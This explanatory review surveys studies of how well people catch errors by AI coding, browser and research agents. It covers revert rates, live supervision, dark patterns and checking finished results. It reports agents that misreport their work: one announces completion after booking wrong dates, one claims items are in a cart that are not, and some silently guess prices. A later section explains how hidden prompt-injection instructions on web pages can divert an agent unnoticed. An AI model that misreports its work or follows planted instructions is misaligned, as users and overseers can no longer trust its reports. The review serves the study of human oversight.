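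Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They did not measure how many errors get through. Their participants were experienced, had generous access to tools and mostly delegated small tasks, so other users may well find checking harder.

Practitioners who write about review in public disagree about what it is for. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to label a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. Some writers see human review as the bottleneck in software delivery, and others would hand it to AI reviewers. Still others worry that developers who stop reading code will stop understanding their own software. The researchers built a causal theory from these accounts. Its main claim is that a team's expertise and the way it organizes review decide whether agents improve or damage its software. They present the theory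 as a proposal to test, because the sources are opinions, some from vendors and some possibly written by AI.

### Errors found after the merge

If reviewers miss an error, a later revert or repair may reveal it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked each of 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate.

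These rates are rough. Kraishan looked for later commits (saved sets of edits) to the file that each pull request had changed most, and counted a revert if the commit message seemed to describe one. This misses cases where someone rewrote the code without mentioning a revert, and it could also count the revert of a different change to the same file. The human changes all came from 810 repositories that agents also worked in, but thousands of the Codex changes came from other repositories, which may partly explain Codex's low rate.

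To find repairs to merged changes, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited the same files within 30 days. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each one corrected the earlier change. Up to the end of June 2025, 20.9% of agent merges had a candidate fix, but only 3.68% (74 of 2,012) had a verified one. The verified rate for human merges was 2.34% (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

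The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to its own merges, but a person may have found the errors and asked the agent to fix them.

Reverts and fixes rank the agents quite differently:

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

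Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. Perhaps projects that use Codex prefer to repair faulty changes instead of reverting them. Claude Code's 3.2% represents only two of 63 pull requests.

Other studies measure how long merged code lasts before anyone modifies it, and their results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) investigates why by analyzing the same 854,139 lines, from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, in 88 ways. When every line was treated as independent, Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. After the analysis accounted for the fact that a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines in one project, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from the other four agents, mostly Copilot, tended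 to last longer than human code.

Even a reliable difference in code survival would be weak evidence about errors, since developers also modify good code to add features. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules, which search commit messages for words such as "fix", agree poorly with human judgments of why someone changed the code.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used such keywords to trace bugs to their origin. Their method, SZZ, finds commits that seem to fix a bug and then identifies the earlier commit that last changed the repaired lines. They compared 2,275 merged agent requests with the same number of human ones. Agents' requests contained a bug-inducing commit slightly less often throughout each project's period of agent use, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter of that period, and even then it was negligible in size. In an earlier evaluation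 of the software they used, about six in ten of the commits it flagged had not introduced a bug (precision 0.39), and it missed a third of those that had (recall 0.67).

### Why these records give no detection rate

Reverts, fixes and bug traces cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so they can't show the total number of errors, which is needed to calculate a detection rate.

A revert rate combines three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of submitted changes that contain an error, *r* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and have repaired before the merge, and *s* the share of the remaining errors that someone later discovers and reverts. If the project merges every change after these repairs, then

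$$\text{revert rate} = e\,(1-r)\,s$$

Two hypothetical projects each merge 100 changes. In the first, 10 changes contain an error, reviewers catch 8, and users discover one of the remaining two. In the second, 20 contain an error, reviewers catch 10, and users discover one of the remaining 10. Both projects revert 1% of their changes, but reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the first and only 50% in the second, which still has nine undiscovered errors in its code.

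A low revert rate can therefore mean that the agent writes good code, that reviewers catch its mistakes, or that nobody has noticed them yet. If a project starts testing its merged code more thoroughly, its revert rate may even rise.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate how many mistakes a code change contains, including those reviewers missed. Ecologists use the method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For code, two reviewers independently search the same version of a change, then compare their lists to see how many mistakes appear on both.

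Let *N* be the unknown total number of errors, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers that the two reviewers find, and *m* the number that both find. If the second reviewer is as likely to find an error on the first reviewer's list as any other error, then *m*/*n*₁ should be close to *n*₂/*N*. Rearranging gives

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose Ana finds 12 errors in a large pull request and Ben finds 10, including 6 that Ana also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. By this estimate, Ana found 60% of the errors, Ben found 50%, and together they found 80%.

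The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared five errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven unseen. If they had shared seven, it would be about 17, with two unseen. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, success rates for the six planted defects ranged from 8% to 75%. Two independent reviewers with those rates would find about 2.4 defects each and share 1.2, so the formula would estimate a total of 4.7. It would predict about one unseen defect when there were really two or three.

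Other violations raise the estimate. If Ana looks only for security flaws and Ben only for wrong calculations, their lists will barely overlap, however thorough they are. False alarms also raise it. If Ben adds four items that aren't errors, his list grows to 14 and the estimated total rises from 20 to 28, so someone has to confirm each finding before counting it.

Ordinary pull requests rarely meet these conditions. Reviewers on GitHub can usually read each other's comments, and the agent may revise the code before the second reviewer looks at it. To use the method, a project would have to give two reviewers the same version of the code and hide each reviewer's findings from the other until both had finished.

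Two AI agents would not automatically be independent either. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. If both agents overlook the same kinds of error, their lists will match closely and the formula's estimate of the errors left to find will be close to zero.

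## Watching an agent act on websites

An agent's actions on a website can take effect before the user has finished checking them. A message goes out as soon as the agent clicks "send", so a user who wants to prevent a mistake has to follow the run as it happens. Reviewers can take a day over a pull request because the shared code doesn't change until someone merges it.

### One booking, click by click

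Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, gave 20 employees of a large technology company a browser agent simulated by a researcher, who moved the mouse from another room. Half used it to look for vacation homes and half to shop online. The researcher deliberately got stuck in one task and made a wrong choice in another.

In the vacation task with the wrong choice, the user asked in a chat panel for a home from September 1 to 5. A gray layer then covered the panel to show that the agent was running, and next to it the user saw the agent's cursor moving across the website. The agent selected the wrong dates, carried on normally, and reported in the chat that it had completed the task. This is a silent defect, like the museum booking for the wrong day.

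In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 runs with an open-source browser agent called CowPilot, whose average times work out at 12 to 13 seconds per agent action. If an agent working at this speed clicks the wrong date, then searches, opens a listing, clicks "reserve" and pays, the user has about 50 seconds to catch the mistake before the payment goes through.

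If an agent selects the wrong dates on a booking site, a user who misses the click can still notice the error later, because the dates usually stay in the search box and appear again in the summary before payment. However, nothing on the page marks them as wrong.

Agents also make errors by failing to click. Websites often tick a box in advance, for instance to share the customer's data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that two agents noted such a box in their reasoning and left it ticked. One reasoned that it didn't need to interact with the box because it was already checked. A user who follows the cursor has no reason to look at the box, because the cursor never goes near it.

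*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents show users a preview of the plan, ask for confirmation before risky steps, let users pause or take over, explain their actions, and favor reversible ones. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study had only a button to interrupt the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that OpenAI's web agent Operator also let users take control of the browser. Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order.

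An interrupt button only helps a user who has already noticed a mistake. A confirmation request prompts the user to check for one, but its timing matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out that confirming every step is tedious, but if the agent asks only at the end, one early error can force a complete restart.

### When users step in

Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study pressed the button when the agent made a mistake or repeated steps without making progress, usually because they wanted to give it a new instruction. In one shopping task, the agent kept searching for a yellow tablet it couldn't find, and one participant wanted to stop it and tell it to ignore the color. Others wished they could send the agent back one step so they wouldn't lose everything it had done correctly.

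Participants were more wary of actions that affected other people or their own money. When the agent tried to contact customer service, one participant found it "a bit scary" that this might start a voice call. Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, but some would let it pay for small things such as a pizza after it had worked correctly a few times.

Participants also generally agreed that they wouldn't watch an agent this closely in everyday use, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. Several said that errors could then easily go unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues asked about reactions and did not measure detection, so the study can't show how many errors users would miss. Participants were also thinking aloud as they watched the agent, so they were probably more attentive than someone at home who has delegated a booking.

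CowCorpus, a dataset of runs that Guo and colleagues recorded, contains real agent errors. Twenty people each used CowPilot to complete ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, and they could pause the agent, act in its place and let it resume. An average run had 7.1 agent actions and 1.6 human actions on the set tasks, and 6.1 agent actions and 0.9 human actions on the tasks people chose themselves.

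The paper also gives totals of 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions, but the averages imply only about 500 human actions. People took about a third of all actions if the totals are right, or about a sixth if the averages are.

Participants gave three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck. It might choose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeat an action that didn't work.
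- The agent was doing something the user didn't want. Sometimes it had ignored part of the instruction, such as a price limit of $100 for shoes. In other cases the user had left something out, and only realized that the brand of toothpaste mattered when the agent picked one.
- The website was too difficult for the agent. Users dealt with dropdown menus and captchas themselves, and sometimes took over before anything had gone wrong because they feared a mistake that they couldn't undo.

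Users therefore don't always intervene because they have noticed a mistake by the agent. They may be correcting their own instruction, for example by naming a brand of toothpaste, or helping the agent by solving a captcha.

Guo and colleagues describe each user's behavior with four measures. Suppose a run has ten actions, and the user takes over for the sixth and seventh, then the agent finishes the task. The frequency of intervention is 1/10, because the user intervened once in ten actions. The intensity is 2/8, or two human actions for eight agent actions. The average position is 0.65, about two thirds of the way through the run. The handback rate is 100%, because the agent continued after the user's only intervention.

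The researchers then had an algorithm sort the 20 users into four groups by these measures:

| Pattern | How often users stepped in | When | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | Let the agent finish |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Took turns with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Handed control back |

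The researchers chose the number of groups, and with only 20 people some groups must be small. The data also don't establish that the collaborative users were the best supervisors. An intervention near the end of a run could be a slow response to an early mistake or a quick response to a late one, and the position measure doesn't distinguish between them. Takeover users may prefer to make the final click themselves. Hands-off users may have missed serious mistakes, or their agents may not have made any.

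Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict at which steps a user would intervene, so that the agent could ask for help only at those points. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained versions of the same models, which did very badly. The better model went from 23.9% to 85.3%, but a rule that always predicts no intervention also scores 85.3%. Unlike the rule, the model found some interventions. Its F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the real interventions without raising false alarms, was 0.30 out of 1.

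Even a model that predicted interventions perfectly would miss the errors that users miss, because its training data mark where people intervened, not where they should have. If a user overlooked a wrong date, the model learns to predict no intervention at that step. Sixteen people rated an agent with this feature 36.8% higher on average than people had rated the original agent. The new agent may well be more pleasant to use, but the ratings don't show that users catch more errors with it.

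### Preventing bad actions and catching them

To test whether a way of supervising an agent works, researchers need to count how often the agent does something problematic and how often the user corrects it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at both in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Their 48 participants supervised an agent on live websites under four strategies, defined by how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved.

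The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users encountered problematic actions than whether they could correct them. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help users as much in intervening successfully once such an action was visible.

These two effects can reduce harm by the same amount. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent takes a problematic action, and *s* the share of those in which the user corrects it. The share of runs with an uncorrected problem is then

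$$p\,(1-s)$$

In a hypothetical example, the agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 runs and users correct half of these, leaving 20. If a plan cuts the 40 to 20 and users still correct half, 10 remain. Better supervision could also leave 10, without a plan, if users corrected 30 of the original 40. Either improvement halves the risk for someone booking a vacation. But the plan doesn't make users better at catching the mistakes that still occur, and a company that relies on users to catch them would overestimate its safeguard.

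Reading an agent's plan might help users prevent misunderstandings, but not mistakes in carrying out the plan. If the agent plans to search in the wrong Springfield, the user can correct it before the run begins. If it correctly plans to book September 1 to 5 but then clicks the wrong date in the calendar, reading the plan would not have helped. Participants in the posed-agent study saw plans similarly, and one described the plan as a way to check that the agent had understood them.

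If so, the problematic actions that remain after a user reviews the plan may be harder to catch than average. Users could then be supervising better even though their success rate is unchanged. Testing this would require planting the same wrong click in runs with and without a plan.

The participants' accounts suggest another reason why more control didn't reliably lead to more successful intervention. According to Chen and colleagues, intervention also depended on whether users recognized that a risky moment required their judgment. Users can press a pause button during any click, but the button doesn't show them which click to stop. Participants also didn't consistently prefer one strategy. Their ratings differed most clearly on trust, and those differences depended on the context.

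### Websites designed to mislead

Some websites use "dark patterns", which are designs that deliberately make the wrong choice easy, such as a false countdown, a confusingly worded consent question or an extra item in the shopping cart. Tang and colleagues tested whether people are better protected from these tricks when they do a task themselves or when they oversee an agent.

The researchers built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one manipulative design. They first tested six agents on the tasks and chose the most cautious, Operator, for the next part. Then 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

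Participants oversaw the agent by watching a video of a run that Operator had already completed. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Using recordings let everyone judge the same agent behavior and avoid long waits, but participants couldn't redirect the agent, and doing nothing had no effect on their own money or data.

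Across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw Operator. The paper says that oversight reduced the risk in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show an improvement in ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Results were slightly worse with oversight in the remaining two, but each figure comes from only ten to twelve people.

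Most of the credit for the easier designs should probably go to Operator. In the first part of the study it had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without help, often by accident, since agents tended to pick the first or cheapest option. On the other five it had stopped to ask the user. If the videos followed the same course, those five are the best indication of what human judgment added:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
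|---|---|---|
| A setting that assumes consent in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%, so oversight seems to have helped with the difficult designs too, but participants still fell for them nearly half the time. Many accepted the unnecessary registration as normal because they were used to it from other websites.

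Participants often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they had not identified the manipulation. They may have objected more readily to everything, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no honest websites on which to count false alarms. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a video, whereas a real user who stops the agent still needs to get the tickets.

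When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered "no" in 66% of the tasks where they oversaw Operator and 59% of those they did alone. With eight tasks per person in each condition, the seven-point gap could be due to chance. It could also be because Operator had already avoided some of the manipulations, leaving less to notice.

The interviews give better evidence that overseeing the agent narrowed participants' attention. Four participants said they looked only at the item the agent had selected and overlooked manipulation elsewhere on the page. Two others inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags but later returned to the website, thought the bags might be a smaller size, and said they would not have chosen them. Operator had made no obvious mistake, but the participant had stopped comparing the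 options.

The layout also divided participants' attention, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something, which left them less time to examine the website. One saw it choose a product and assumed it was the cheapest.

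### When a page diverts the agent

Some websites are designed to manipulate whoever uses them. A page can also contain instructions, meant only for an AI agent, to do something the user never requested. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The documentation for one of Microsoft's computer-using agents warns that such instructions may be hidden in web pages or screenshots, and recommends running these agents in trusted, isolated environments.

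According to the same documentation, a company can name a person for the agent to contact when it needs confirmation or more information. That person can help only if the agent asks. An agent that mistakes a planted instruction for part of its task may go ahead without asking, so someone would have to notice from its behavior that it had changed course.

None of the four studies above measured how often people notice that a prompt injection has diverted an agent. Tang and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate problem from manipulative design. Their participants could see the misleading checkbox or question on the page, but users can't see a hidden instruction, so the figures of 25% to 82% from the study's five hardest designs can't be used as an estimate for a diverted agent.

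The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on what the agent does next. Leaving a hotel website in the middle of a booking to open the user's email is much more conspicuous than failing to untick a box. If the agent chooses a different hotel from the same list, the diversion looks like an ordinary choice. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study tended to intervene at the first sign of unexpected behavior and otherwise accepted what the agent did. Many couldn't tell why it had chosen one product over another, so they would have had little reason to question its choice of hotel.

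An agent's ordinary mistakes make even its strange behavior harder to interpret. CowPilot's users regularly saw the agent click the wrong element or repeat itself. People used to such errors may assume that an agent diverted by a planted instruction has made another harmless mistake, correct that one step and let the agent continue. The instruction could still influence its later actions.

An experiment could measure this by showing people diverted runs mixed with normal ones, including normal runs with harmless mistakes. It would need to record how often people stopped each kind of run, and how long after the first unrequested action they stopped it. Participants would also need to be unaware that the experiment was about diversions, because people who expect an attack will watch much more closely than people who think they are booking a hotel.

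## Judging the finished result of a multi-step task

Users who delegate a task so they can do something else come back to a finished answer and a record of the agent's steps. They often have more time to check it than someone supervising live, because a wrong answer does no harm until they rely on it. But they didn't watch the agent make its choices, so they have to reconstruct those choices from the record.

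Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this situation with Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, the agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe website to a file, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation. These errors remained after participants had a chance to step in. The figures don't measure how many errors went unnoticed, because some participants noticed a problem and still ended up with a wrong result.

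In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the agent's log that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled through the website's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible.

### A guessed price in a correct calculation

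The aquarium task was for two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. If *a*, *y* and *t* are the day-ticket prices for an adult, the five-year-old and the toddler, and *P* is the total price of the passes, then

$$\text{savings} = 4\,(2a + y + t) - P$$

Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the five-year-old's costs $30, the toddler gets in free and the passes cost $300. (These prices are invented.) Day tickets would come to $440, so the family saves $140 with the passes. If the agent can't find the child's price and guesses $20, it will report savings of $100. The $10 error in the ticket price becomes a $40 error in the savings, but $100 is believable, and a user who redoes the arithmetic with the agent's prices will get the same answer.

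The real agent guessed the youth price in six runs. Three of the users noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. Even after a user notices a guess, someone still has to find the actual price.

Several participants checked an answer only if something in it looked unlikely, and a guessed price usually looks plausible. Some didn't check even when they were suspicious. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Others wanted to check but found the trace long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed while the agent was working.

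### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of a finished run. They made the displays by hand from GPT-4o runs, and participants could still open the full trace.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a check mark next to those the agent had apparently met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made.

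Eight of the twelve participants had taken part in the first study. They imagined that they were returning to a task they had delegated, and said whether the result was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information they had. The percentages of wrong results recognized match the following counts, which the paper does not give:

| Display | Wrong results recognized | Right results recognized | Average time |
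|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but perhaps not because of its design. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong results, and some errors were probably easier to suspect than others. One flowchart error was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which few people would recognize as wrong. One specification error was a report that no gym near a New York park offered early classes, which anyone might doubt.

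The scoring also varied between displays. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues decided before the analysis to accept "insufficient information" as a correct answer for some tasks. These included both tasks with wrong results in the citation display, but only one of the two in each of the other displays. Participants spent more time with the specification and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). The extra reading may have helped them as much as the list of requirements did.

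Participants' written comments about their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Six of the twelve accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One explained that they "could follow a similar process". Another found it logical that the agent had visited the website and looked through its directory of people.

Looking at the process works as a check when the agent has left out a step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended, and a participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But an agent can also take all the right steps and carry one out badly. If it opens the correct page but misreads a price, the flowchart will look the same as if it had read the price correctly.

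How much a reasonable process should reassure the user depends on how often wrong runs look reasonable too. If *S* stands for a process that looks sensible, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid S)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid\text{right})}{P(S\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks sensible in 95% of right runs and 20% of wrong ones. An answer whose process looks sensible then has an 83% chance of being right, up from 50%. If 80% of wrong runs also look sensible, the chance is only 54%. An agent that plans well but sometimes gets details wrong is closer to the second case, so users may find its process convincing even though it doesn't help them much in judging whether the answer is right.

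Supporting evidence can mislead people in the same way. One Magentic-UI participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have relied on themselves. Others overlooked evidence against the answer because they opened only some of the screenshots. In the first crowd experiment of *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations tended to make correct claims about data seem more accurate to readers. That effect is desirable for correct claims, but evidence also reassured the Magentic-UI participants about wrong answers.

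*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the trace (the full record of the run) contradicted the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. A person who read the whole trace would therefore have had a chance to catch many of these errors. In the other 28% of failed runs, the user would have needed to look elsewhere, such as on the original website.

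### Faster checking and more confidence

In the third study, a more controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with roughly the original Magentic-UI display and four with a new one. Half of the results in each set were wrong. The runs used GPT-5. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

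The new display kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions from the specification. Users could click a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one.

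The paper doesn't report how many errors participants caught, but its averages are enough to calculate the number. Participants made 48 judgments with each display, so the two accuracies correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments. They rejected correct results only with the original display, and the mean and spread of their confidence ratings for these rejections fit just two ratings, a 1 and a 2. Two such rejections would mean that participants caught 13 wrong results with each display. The average times lead to the same counts.

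| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

By this arithmetic, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, and two false alarms in 24 could easily be chance. The detection rate was 54% with both displays, but with so few judgments, the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The new display might therefore still help or hurt detection.

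Participants found errors 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, but the confidence interval includes zero. Across all tasks, including those where they missed an error or the result was right, they were only about 12 seconds faster. Participants were also reading a finished record, so these results don't show that the display would help them stop a running agent any sooner.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, participants who accepted a wrong result were 1.41 points less confident than those who accepted a right one. That doubt could be useful, since an unsure user might check again before paying. With the new display, participants were slightly more confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the right ones. Average confidence in accepted wrong results rose from 3.64 with the original display to 4.82 with the new one, but each average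 comes from only 11 missed errors, and the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes zero.

The check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly claimed that a requirement had been met, participants saw a green check mark next to it. A user could mistake that mark for independent confirmation of the agent's claim.

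Incomplete answers are particularly hard to catch by following links to the evidence. One task asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The correct answer had three names, and the agent gave only one. A participant who checked that person would find that she belonged on the list, but would have to check the other board members to find the two missing names. One participant said they could check whether certain facts were right, but had to trust that the agent had searched completely.

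A second study, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), also found that a better display saved time without clearly improving accuracy. It examined 96 finished runs by web agents and found that only about three of the twelve steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling and failed attempts. The study's system, also called HANSEL, uses GPT-5.4 to pick out the pages the agent relied on and opens them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In one run, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who noticed this could change the location on the page and read off the right answer.

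Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people eight agent answers each, half of them wrong, and asked them to submit the correct answer. They compared HANSEL with an ordinary display of the agent's answer, links to its sources and the step-by-step trace. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 17 of 28 cases (60.7%) with the ordinary display and 19 of 28 (67.9%) with HANSEL. The difference in accuracy across all tasks was not statistically significant. For answers that participants got right, HANSEL significantly reduced the average time, from 168 to 130 seconds.

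The task was harder than the one in the Magentic-UI study because participants had to correct the answer as well as reject it. Some may have noticed an error but not found the right answer in the five minutes they had, so the share who detected errors could be higher than 61% or 68%.

With the ordinary display, participants often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. Only two of the 42 correct answers came from participants who never left the display, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. Repeating the task checks it thoroughly but uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Many participants in the controlled Magentic-UI study also redid tasks themselves, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this evened out the results of the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use, so detection could be lower there with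 either display.

### Comparing the output with what should have happened

A user who knows the subject can check whether the result makes sense without retracing the agent's steps. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who used a team of agents to map thin films of nanoparticles with an X-ray beam. The agents ran in Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents that controlled the instrument, analyzed the data, chose the next measurement point and plotted the results. The scientist followed the results as they came in and could redirect the team during the experiment.

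After three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours, an automated audit checked every message to identify who had introduced each error and who had caught it. The scientist caught 3 of the specialist agents' 24 errors (12%) in the first session, 8 of 64 (12%) in the second and 15 of 57 (26%) in the third.

These percentages, like revert rates, leave out the errors that nobody caught, so they don't measure detection rates. A low share can mean that the scientist missed many errors or that the agents corrected many before the scientist had a chance to catch them. The rise to 26% also can't be attributed to practice, because there was only one scientist and the three experiments were different.

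The labels are also uncertain because language models assigned them. A human annotator checked 21 of the audit's reconstructions of how an error had been introduced, caught and fixed, and confirmed 18 of them.

In the third session, the team set the minimum distance between measurement points to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A bug in the program had kept the setting from taking effect, and a specialist agent then fixed it. Anyone who had checked only the setting would have missed the error. The scientist also noticed from the results that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong type of structure.

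Luthra and colleagues describe two complementary ways of checking. Agents often traced problems through code and logs, while the scientist judged whether the output made physical sense. Most people can't judge an answer about an unfamiliar mutual fund or a family's aquarium savings in the same way, because not knowing the answer is why they asked the agent.

### Checking a long research report

A research report is harder to check than a single answer because it contains many claims. Deep research agents search dozens of web pages and write up what they find, with citations. Readers who click on a citation will notice if it leads nowhere. If the page exists but doesn't support the claim, they have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim to notice the error.

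*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, DRBench, in which the cited pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with web search. At those rates, a report with 50 cited claims would contain 11 unsupported claims if Deep Research wrote it and three if Claude did.

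Suppose a reader checks five of the 50 citations at random and judges each one correctly. The reader has a 73% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim if the report contains 11, and a 28% chance if it contains three. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the whole report is sound, especially when the agent is fairly reliable. Readers can do better by checking the claims their decision depends on, but this won't reveal an important study that the agent left out.

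Researchers have assessed such reports in their own field. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) covers a small number of literature surveys on language technology by Google's and OpenAI's tools. It reports that the rate of misinformation was not especially high, but that missing or incorrect sources made errors harder to identify and verify. The evaluators may therefore have missed some errors.

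In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators largely agreed with an algorithm that looks for unfaithful sentences and faulty citations in these reports. But annotators know that checking is their job, while someone reading a report to learn about a subject has to decide whether to check it and which claims to check. Researchers could measure how well readers do this by planting unsupported claims and omissions in a report and asking people to use it to make a decision, without telling them that it contains errors.

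*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those asked about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The answers cover generative AI in general and don't show how thoroughly people check or what they miss. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also checked, but often verified something easy, such as a calculation, when the error was elsewhere.

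### When the user's idea of a correct result changes

Users don't always know in advance what would count as a correct result. In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants changed the task after seeing part of the result. Some added dishes to their order once they saw the menu. Another wanted a table comparing several restaurants after the original restaurant's website caused problems.

Others lowered their standards. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". Five recipes are enough for someone looking for dinner ideas, but not for someone listing the dishes that a guest with a tuna allergy must avoid. The agent's work is the same in both cases, and only the user can judge whether the omission is an error.

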